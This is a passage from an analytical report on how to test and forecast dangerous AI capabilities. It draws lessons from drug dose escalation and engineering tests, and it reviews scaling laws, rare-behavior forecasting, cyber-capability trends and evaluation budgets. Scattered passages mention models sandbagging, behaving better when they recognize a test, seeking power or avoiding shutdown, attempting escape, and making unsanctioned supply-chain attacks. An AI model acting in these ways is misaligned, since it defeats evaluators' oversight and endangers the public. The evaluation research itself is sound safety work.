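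*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* reviewed 84 trials and found that 3+3 trials gave an average of nine patients doses above the maximum tolerated one, compared with four in trials that used a modified version of continual reassessment. Only six trials used the modified version, and the choice of method wasn't random, so differences between the drugs may explain some of the gap. The 3+3 rule is still the most common, though *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports that its share of trials fell from 88% in an earlier review to 74% in 2020–2022. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* suggests that the rule is popular partly because it is simple and transparent. The newer methods depend on the curves the doctors choose, much as SafeOpt depends on its assumptions about smoothness. If the drug were harsher than the harshest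 curve in the table, even overdose control could choose a dangerous dose.

### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers at a London hospital received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero had designed to stimulate the immune system's T cells. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that the volunteers got the drug at about the same time and were all in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. All six survived, though *Living in LALA land* says some had permanent injuries.

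The trial's designers had used animal tests to predict a harmless dose, then set the starting dose at a fraction of it. According to *TGN1412*, this "proved dangerously wrong", possibly because the drug's target differs subtly between monkeys and people. The designers had done too few tests on human cells, and they should have been more cautious because the monkeys had released some cytokines.

The doctors dosed the six volunteers almost together, so one bad prediction led to six injuries. The reactions started within minutes, so if the doctors had treated one volunteer and waited a day, they would have harmed only that person. Staggering doses helps most when a drug harms nearly everyone. If a drug harmed 30% of people, dosing six at once would injure 1.8 on average, while dosing the same six one at a time and stopping at the first reaction would injure 0.88. Staggering also works only if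 the gap between doses is longer than the time a reaction takes to appear.

AI evaluators could easily take the same precaution. An evaluator who plans sixty runs could start one and examine everything the model did before starting the others. Copies of a model resemble the six volunteers, because whatever makes one copy dangerous is present in all of them. But this precaution catches only harm that shows up quickly.

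### What makes these methods work

Four conditions help these methods work: testers have many copies to test, failures are cheap and contained, the physics is well understood, and a warning signal appears before failure. None of the methods needs all four. Destructive testing needs no warning signal because breaking a sample costs little. Flutter testers must avoid failure, but they have a warning signal and a theory that explains it.

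| Test | Many copies | Cheap, contained failure | Known physics | Signal before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive test | Yes | Yes | Helpful | Not needed |
| Proof test | Not needed | Usually | Yes | Not needed |
| Flutter test | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| Dose escalation | Yes, but people differ | Partly | Weak | Usually |
| AI near a danger threshold | Yes, and identical | Not for irreversible harm | No | Unknown |

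The biggest advantage of AI in testing is that models can be copied exactly. An evaluator can run a thousand copies of a model and delete them afterwards, and the results apply directly to the identical copies that customers will use. Engineers who break a sample of chain links have to estimate the strength of the others. But results from one AI model don't carry over to the next, which is a new design.

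Having cheap copies to test does not limit the harm a failure can cause. If a factory tests 15 links that each have a 6.7% chance of breaking, it loses one on average and can sell the rest. If a developer tests 15 AI models and one of the tests causes an irreversible catastrophe, everyone bears the loss, including people who had no part in the testing.

The proof-test example shows how reliable containment would have to be. A catastrophe that escapes a test is as bad as one that starts in use, so a test failure is less harmful only if the sandbox usually contains it. Suppose hard testing provokes a catastrophic act in 6.7% of models and ordinary use would provoke one in 0.62%. Testing then reduces total risk only if fewer than about one in 11 of the acts provoked in testing escape the sandbox. This assumes the developer would otherwise release the model untested. Testing is harder to justify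 if the developer could hold the model back instead.

AI tests have one advantage over proof tests, which find a weak link only by breaking it. An evaluator can find out that a model is able to attack a power station without letting it attack one. It is harder to test what a model tends to do without risking the harm itself. The most direct way to find out whether a model would try to escape if it could is to give it a real chance.

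Proof testing applies to AI in a limited way. Evaluators can try harder than any likely attacker could to draw out a model's abilities, as an engineer loads a part beyond its service load. If the model still can't do the dangerous task, attackers probably can't make it do so either. But no formula like the one for cracks converts this result into a limit on the model's hidden abilities. New tools and techniques also reduce the safety margin over time, as crack growth does in a part. Engineers can use measured rates of crack growth to calculate when to repeat the test, but the gains GPT-4 Turbo made with Naptime's software suggest that nobody can do this reliably for AI.

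The lack of comparable physics for AI matters most for the warning signal. A test pilot can approach the flutter speed because engineers know from theory and many earlier aircraft what to watch. An AI model that completes 20 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack could be stuck on a hard step or about to finish. If its scores behave like the damping of wing B, steady results would be falsely reassuring. Researchers can partly check whether dangerous abilities appear gradually enough to give a warning, without approaching the threshold, by testing how well results from small models predict those of larger ones.

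## Experiments on predicting a large model's dangerous abilities from smaller ones

A developer could train several small models that are probably well below the danger threshold, measure what each can do, and fit a trend to predict what a larger model could do. If the prediction were accurate enough, the developer could decide whether to build the larger model without testing it. How well this works depends mostly on what the developer is trying to predict.

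### Predicting the training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Researchers measure loss in nats, and a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the correct piece a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

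The loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computing power on training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of this scaling law:

*L* = *h* + *c*/*C*^γ

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, or "compute", and *h* is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. Researchers estimate *h*, *c* and γ from small models. A more detailed version, *L* = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β, separates the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable numbers inside the model) from the amount of training text *D*. *C* is about 6*ND*.

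The table uses the simpler formula with made-up constants: *h* = 1.5, *c* = 1 and γ = 0.2.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss in nats | Typical probability given to the correct piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 1.66 | 19% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 37% of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor. A developer who had trained only the three smallest models could work out the constants and predict the loss of the largest, which uses 100 times as much compute as any of them.

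### Predicting a particular ability

The loss is an average over all the text, and a dangerous ability affects only a tiny part of that text. In the table, the last tenfold increase raises the typical probability from 17% to 19%. A developer can't tell from this whether the model has learned to write a working cyberattack.

Researchers therefore fit a separate curve for each ability. A success rate has to stay between 0 and 100%, so they often use an S-shaped curve, in which the log odds of success rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

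ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)] = α + β ln *C*,

where *y* is the success rate.

Small measurement errors at the bottom of this curve can cause large errors in prediction. Suppose a small model solves 2% of the tasks in a test, and a model with four times the compute solves 5%. The curve then predicts that a model with 64 times the second model's compute will solve 47%. But if the first model's true rate was 1%, the prediction becomes 88%, and if it was 3%, the prediction becomes 21%. An error of one percentage point is normal on a test of 200 tasks. The loss doesn't have this problem, because researchers can average it over millions of words.

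The best-known successful prediction is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that OpenAI predicted performance on particular tasks from models with 1,000 times less compute. But they point out that such predictions work for tasks on which the smaller models already do better than chance. A developer worried about a new dangerous ability may have only models that can't do it at all.

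### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved suddenly. If dangerous abilities behave like this, every small model will fail the test and the developer will have no trend to fit.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only if the model gets every part of the answer right. Suppose, for example, that a cyberattack has 32 equally hard steps and the model has to stop at its first failure.

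| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

The model's skill at each step improves gradually, while its chance of completing the attack stays near zero and then rises sharply. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would call this rise sudden, but could have predicted it by counting completed steps.

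AISI has a simulated attack of this length, called "The Last Ones". Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the steps were equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% at each step, so a difference of about two percentage points per step would have doubled the rate of completed attacks.

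Snell and colleagues object to Schaeffer's argument because the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters in many practical settings. An attacker who gets through 31 of 32 steps, for example, may have achieved nothing. They also found sudden improvements on two standard tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and CommonsenseQA, even when they scored models by the probability given to the correct answer, which can rise gradually.

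Ruan and colleagues offer another explanation: the early studies had too few models. With only five models spread over a very wide range of compute, a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump. They tested many more models on four tasks that Wei had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and found smooth S-shaped curves.

The evidence now suggests that many of these jumps are steep curves that looked like jumps because researchers used a coarse score or tested too few models. A steep curve can still give developers a warning if they measure partial progress. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are trying partial-credit scoring and breaking hard tasks into component skills for this reason. But the steps in a real attack aren't equally hard, so the average number of completed steps may not predict when a model will get past the hardest one.

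### Predicting one test from others

Ruan and colleagues' own method uses many existing models instead of a specially trained series. They collected the scores of 77 publicly available models from 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and similar skills. They compressed each model's scores into three numbers, roughly its general, reasoning and programming ability, which accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's success rate on a harder task from its three numbers.

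To test the method, they fitted the curves on the 47 models with the least compute and predicted the success rates of the other 30. The mean squared error was much smaller than when they predicted from compute alone, probably because some model families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. They also varied the cutoff between weaker and stronger models. On the tasks that Wei had called emergent, their method had the lower overall error in seven of eight comparisons.

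The same approach predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is weaker evidence, since the paper held out only the top tenth of the models on each of two agent tests. For a better check, the paper compared predictions published in May 2024 with the results of 20 newer models four months later, including one with 405 billion parameters. Most predictions held up reasonably well, although those for plain prompting on school mathematics were somewhat off.

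The method needs a new model's scores on the standard tests, so it can't tell a developer what a model will do before anyone has trained it. It could still make testing less hazardous, because a developer who has trained a model could use its scores on harmless tests of mathematics and programming to estimate how it would do on a dangerous test.

Such an estimate requires some weaker models that can already do part of the dangerous task. For a later set of harder tests, Ruan and colleagues had to include larger models in the fit because the smaller ones hardly scored. The standard tests also have to cover the relevant skills. Their predictions for a phonetic transcription task missed the true trend, and they suggest this may be because the eight tests don't cover the skills it requires. Predictions about laboratory technique, which matters for biological weapons, could easily fail for the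 same reason.

A developer wouldn't need many models to make these predictions. Ruan and colleagues chose which models to evaluate using optimal experiment design, a method for finding the most informative measurements. When they predicted the effect of new prompting techniques, 12 models chosen this way gave almost the same curves as all 47, while a random choice of models did much worse.

### Fine-tuning a small model to predict a larger one

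When every available model performs at chance level on a task, Snell and colleagues fine-tune the models, which means training them further on that task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to improve at a higher loss, so a small fine-tuned model can do what only a larger model can do without fine-tuning. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier the improvement began.

They describe performance as flat until the loss falls to a certain point *E*, and then rising in a straight line:

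performance = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0).

The point *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *m*.

They estimate the constants by fine-tuning small models on different amounts of data. They then reduce *D* to the few examples a prompt normally contains, which gives the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to improve.

Their experiments used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved partway through training. They fitted the formula on the smallest model and checked it against the other two. On all four tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the larger models began to improve.

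Snell and colleagues then left out more of the saved copies to find how far ahead they could predict. They could predict general knowledge from models with 4.3 times less compute. The factor was 3.9 for mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. They note that these are far short of the factor of 1,000 in the GPT-4 report.

An error of 0.1 nats may correspond to a large difference in model size. In another experiment, they predicted that the LLaMA 2 family would start to solve problems from a difficult programming test once loss fell about 0.15 nats below that of its largest model. They estimated that this would take a model of about 325 billion parameters (plausibly 250 to 500 billion), compared with 70 billion for the largest that existed. If 0.15 nats corresponds to a factor of 4.6 in size, 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of nearly three. The factor was probably smaller for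 the OpenLLaMA models, because loss falls faster at small scales. Nobody can check the LLaMA 2 prediction without building the larger model.

Given this result, if a developer fine-tunes its current model on a dangerous task and the model learns to do it, the next model may be able to do it without fine-tuning. A developer can therefore also use a single test with heavy elicitation to forecast the abilities of a model with perhaps two to four times the compute. But the fine-tuned copy is more dangerous than the original, so forecasting this way is safer than testing the larger model only if the smaller one is well below the danger threshold.

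Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when a task combines many different skills, as most agent tasks do. Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task done successfully. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers can't train a model on a kind of attack that no human has thought of yet, so this method can't predict when a model will discover one.

### Forecasting rare behavior

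A developer may also want to predict how often a model it has already built will do something harmful once millions of people use it. A test usually has hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model receives billions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use near misses to make this prediction in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model that refuses a request for a dangerous recipe may still have a small chance of giving it, in which case repeated attempts will eventually succeed. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they predict how the highest probability will grow as the number of queries grows.

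Let *p* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method defines a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*) and assumes that, for rare enough queries, ln(1/*n*) is a linear function of ψ. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to rarer queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 5%, the worst in 100,000 about 13%, and the worst in a million about 26%. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries and saw no harmful answer could still predict that one was likely to appear in wide use.

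For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries that might extract instructions. They used up to 1,000 of these to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the untuned versions of both. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which doesn't require generating any answers.

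The predictions were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time, but they were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same predictions, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which assumed a bell curve for the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Many of the probabilities were so small that even large relative errors could be small in absolute terms, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. When 900 queries were used to make predictions for 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within one order of magnitude.

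The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by giving a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs the forecast. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in more open situations.

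For single answers like these, the method could replace much of the brute-force testing, because an evaluator doesn't need to run the model until it succeeds and nobody has to carry out the harmful instructions. The method is much harder to apply to an agent that works for 40 hours, because no single calculation gives the probability of a long sequence of actions.

The method also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones the model will receive later. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Queries sampled from past users may therefore not represent those of a careful attacker.

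A more recent paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also uses extreme value theory, the statistics of very rare events, to predict risk on new queries. If *F* is the share of queries whose risk is below some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. If one query in 10,000 exceeds the limit, 10,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including one. The experiment split 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions) into 30% for estimating the risk and 70% for checking the prediction. The prediction therefore covered about 2.3 times as many queries as the estimate used, a much shorter extrapolation than Jones and colleagues attempted.

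### How forecasts of hacking ability have fared

AISI has published the most relevant forecast of a dangerous ability. It measures how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model can complete on its own. According to CyberScoop, AISI's estimate uses the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The trend in this length can be used to estimate how soon models might manage much longer attacks.

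In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete autonomously was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

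The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar acceleration. Lyptus tested models on tasks that ten professional security experts had also attempted, and estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Its figures are for tasks that models complete half of the time, so they are not directly comparable with AISI's.

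Suppose a developer believes that the danger threshold lies at tasks ten times as long as its current model can do. Reaching it would take 3.3 doublings, or about 27 months at the November rate and 16 months at the revised February rate. A developer that had planned its safeguards around the November rate would have lost almost a year of expected preparation time in three months. After newer models came out, even the February rate looked too slow.

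All of these errors were in the dangerous direction. Two revisions are too few to show that such forecasts are usually too slow, but a straight line through past results can't predict an acceleration that hasn't begun. Some of the apparent change may come from the tests themselves, since AISI found that the limit on an agent's computing budget affects how fast progress appears.

### Testing at intervals

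Developers can rely less on forecasts by testing again after every modest increase in ability. Some safety frameworks measure the increase in "effective compute", which Barnett and Thiergart say includes better algorithms as well as more computing power. If a developer doubles its compute and adopts a training method that is twice as efficient, its effective compute grows fourfold.

This approach assumes that a model will show a warning sign, or precursor ability, before it becomes dangerous. A developer that finds no warning sign assumes that it can safely scale up to the next test. This works only if no model goes from showing no warning sign to being dangerous within a single interval between tests.

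Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the tests fall at random points. If models become dangerous at three times the effective compute at which they first show the warning sign, the developer has a 79% chance of testing between those two points. The chance is 50% if they become dangerous at twice the effective compute, and 29% if they do so at 1.5 times. When no test falls between those points, the first test that finds the warning sign is on a model that is already dangerous.

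The steepness of the curve matters in the same way. In the earlier example, where success rose from 2% to 5% with four times the compute, the log odds rose by 0.95. At that rate, it would take about six more fourfold increases in compute for success to rise from 5% to 95%. If the log odds rose by 6 with each increase instead, one would be enough.

The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a fourfold interval may be too long for some abilities. Snell and colleagues could predict fourfold ahead for general knowledge and nearly as far for mathematics, but only about twofold ahead for grammar and common sense. These are ordinary skills, and nobody knows whether dangerous ones would be easier or harder to predict.

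Shorter intervals don't help if the warning sign and the dangerous ability appear together. Barnett and Thiergart suggest this could happen if a third factor causes both, such as a better way of eliciting abilities. Effective compute is also hard to estimate, and new tools can improve a model without retraining.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) therefore proposes testing on additional occasions, such as when a model is given a new tool like web search or when outsiders release new software for running agents. The Frontier Model Forum says that many developers run full testing after a set time or a set rise in test scores, even for models that seem far from the threshold. Time limits have to change with the forecast. In six months, the length of cyber tasks would grow by a factor of 1.7 at AISI's November rate and 2.4 at its February rate. To keep growth between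 tests to a factor of 1.7 at the February rate, a developer would have to test every three and a half months.

### Using a forecast to decide whether to test

Even an unreliable forecast can be useful before a dangerous test. The earlier example assumed a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, a gain of 1 and a loss of 20. Under those assumptions, a test that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.61 − 1.8*h*, where *h* is the chance that the test triggers the loss in an unsafe model.

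Suppose that the developer also has a forecast that is right 80% of the time and carries no hazard. If it relies on the forecast alone, the value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.32. If it tests only after a favorable forecast, and scales only if the model also passes the test, the value is

0.648 − 0.4 × [*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.1] = 0.608 − 0.36*h*.

This is better than testing every model unless *h* is below about 0.14%. The developer tests only one in five unsafe models, so the test has far fewer chances to cause harm. The break-even hazard rises from 0.34 to 0.8, because the developer now tests mostly models that are probably safe.

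With a loss of 1,000, the developer should still refrain, because 0.2% of all models would be unsafe and pass both checks. The calculation also assumes that the forecast and the test make independent mistakes. If both depend on the same weak elicitation, they may miss the same ability, and the forecast adds less.

A forecast can also reveal that something is wrong with a test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an unexpectedly low score may mean that the evaluators set up the test badly or that the model performed poorly on purpose. A developer can only recognize such a score if it has a prediction to compare it with.

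### From a score to actual harm

All these methods predict scores, but a developer needs to know how much harm a model could cause. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers can't yet reliably predict how a higher benchmark score translates into real-world ability. Small improvements may also matter more near a threshold than far below it, so a relationship between scores and harm that held for earlier models may not hold for the next one.

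The harm also depends on how many people try to cause it. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack, each with a 0.01% chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year. If a new model raises each person's chance to 0.1%, the expected number rises to 0.1. If the model also makes the attack seem easy enough that 1,000 people try, it rises to 1. A forecast of the model's score helps estimate each person's chance of success, but no scaling law predicts how many people will try.

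AISI says it can't assess risk from test results without detailed models of how the harm would happen. It has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area doesn't show that the model would be of little help in another. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, AISI concluded that the cyber trend does not show when models will reach particular thresholds or how they will perform against defended company networks.

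### Conduct that smaller models never showed

A developer can fit a trend only to a behavior that somebody has thought of and that some existing model shows. In Jones and colleagues' method, a person must first define the behavior. If it never appears in 1,000 runs of each small model, the rule of three puts its rate below 0.3% in each, but the developer has no trend to extrapolate. The rate in a larger model could stay near zero or rise steeply.

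Larger models may also gain new kinds of abilities. The Frontier Model Forum gives computer use and extended reasoning as examples, which may need their own tests even if the model scores lower on older ones. Someone forecasting from the older tests would wrongly conclude that nothing important had changed.

Once evaluators know about a behavior, they can track it. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra makes unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But AISI made this comparison only after its July incident, too late to predict it.

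Trends from small models could be especially misleading about whether a large model behaves honestly during tests. A small model that can't tell when it is being tested will probably behave the same way in a test as in use. A larger one may recognize a test and behave better during it, so measured bad behavior could fall as models grow while actual bad behavior rises. To find out whether this is happening, a developer has to observe the large model itself.

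## Measurements of what extra testing effort reveals

How much a developer learns by observing a large model depends partly on how long the developer lets it work. Evaluators usually give each attempt a token budget, which caps how much text the model can read and write, including its reasoning. A token is usually a word or part of a word. If the model reaches the cap before it finishes, the evaluator records a failure. In 2026, AISI measured how many of these failures become successes when evaluators raise the cap.

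### Raising the cap on hacking tests

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

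In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

A single attempt costs little even at the 50-million-token cap, where AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A serious attacker could easily pay that, so an evaluator who stops at 2 million tokens underestimates what the attacker could achieve. Evaluators pay much more in total because they have to run many tasks many times. AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's effect from that of the software around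 it.

Models also seem able to handle longer tasks when tested with a larger budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the hacking tasks frontier models complete 80% of the time are roughly 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million. If a developer thinks the danger threshold lies at 20-hour tasks, it would conclude from the smaller budget that the threshold is ten times the length its model can handle, or nearly 16 months away if task length doubles every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the threshold would be 1.4 times that length and less than three months away.

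For models released over the past year, the trend also looks about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. A small budget therefore understates both models' abilities and how fast they are growing.

The likely reason is that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI found this pattern in 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, though with a lot of variation. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At the March prices, a billion tokens would cost between $200 and $1,200.

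### Where a larger budget stops helping

Extra tokens help more in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same simple agent software and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. The models could submit answers repeatedly. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without it.

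The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest one that evaluators typically use.

| Test | Highest typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
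| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. Budgets still matter on the two software tests, despite the small gains there. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on both tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of the improvement comes before the highest typical budget, so only evaluators who already use large budgets can ignore the effect of a larger one.

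McFadyen and colleagues also included results from two hacking tests. On a set of 71 short challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On the other test, The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

Extra tokens probably help most when a model can check its own work and correct its mistakes. A model can tell whether a hacking exploit worked and keep trying until it succeeds, but it gets no such signal from a medical answer. Unfortunately, extra effort reveals the most in hacking, where the model has tools and a network to attack and extra actions are most likely to cause harm.

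A flat curve can also mean that the test has too few hard tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. A larger budget could hardly have raised their scores, but those scores don't show how the models would do on harder tasks. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve stops getting harder as the budget grows. This will work only if the test includes tasks the model can't solve.

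A flat curve may also reflect poor elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple set-up. Better software might have helped on HealthBench, for example, as Naptime's software helped GPT-4 Turbo on memory flaws.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, suggests that a single score is enough if the score levels off at a modest budget. Otherwise, evaluators need to report how the score changes with spending.

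### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can use the same number of tokens on one long run or several shorter ones. Short runs are safer if the evaluator examines each one before starting the next, for the same reason that doctors should stagger the first doses of a new drug. But they are a good substitute for one long run only if they reveal as much.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, counting the ten as a success if at least one succeeded. At the full budget, using ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gains were much smaller on the tests where a model works with tools over many steps: from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench.

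On those three tests, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget was large, at least 23 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also benefited less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

The comparison did not include hacking tests, but those also require long sequences of steps. An evaluator who keeps runs short enough to inspect each one will therefore probably miss some of a new agent's abilities. Monitoring long runs live avoids this problem if the monitor can stop the agent in time.

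### How much testing a rising curve justifies

The earlier formula for the best number of runs assumed that knowledge levels off quickly. If knowledge instead rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, as AISI's success rates roughly do, the best budget depends much more on the hazard. Let the value of testing with *n* million tokens be *k* ln *n*, and let each million tokens add an expected harm of *c*. The net value is highest at *n* = *k*/*c*.

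If each doubling of the token budget is worth 0.05, *k* is about 0.072. With an expected harm of 0.001 per million tokens, the best budget is then 72 million tokens. Doubling the harm halves the best budget to 36 million, whereas in the earlier example it removed only 14 of about 36 runs. If the harm is ten times as large, the best budget is about 7 million, so an evaluator who knows the harm only to within a factor of ten knows the best budget only to within a factor of ten.

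This calculation also values every extra point of success equally, although a point that couldn't change the developer's decision is worth nothing.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Longer attempts cost more, so evaluators want to avoid unnecessary ones. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, a free tool that AISI developed to end an evaluation early. It works as follows:

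1. The evaluator plans a number of questions and repetitions, and puts the questions in random order.
2. As results arrive, optstop estimates the success rate on each question and on the whole test. It uses a Bayesian model that combines information across questions while allowing some to be harder than others.
3. It calculates a credible interval, which is a range that should contain the true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default).
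4. It stops repeating a question, or ends the whole test, when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. It also stops if the interval has almost ceased to shrink.
5. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to the end of its plan.

The main danger is stopping before a rare success occurs. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. In a simplified version of the rule, if every attempt fails and the evaluator started with no opinion about the success rate, the 97% interval becomes narrower than five points after about 68 attempts. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 50% chance of failing all of them. Multiplying the width by five extends testing to about 350 attempts, which reduces that chance to 3%.

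Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of score and three levels of performance. Almost all had 200 questions with ten repetitions each, or 2,000 trials. He ran every trial and recorded when optstop would have stopped. It would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

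These results come from question-and-answer and writing tests, with models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. None of the nine settings involved an agent that works for hours, and the success rate was never below 1%, so these tests didn't cover the safeguard, which Pilditch checked separately. In a simulation of the underlying model, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the savings may be smaller for evaluations that plan fewer trials.

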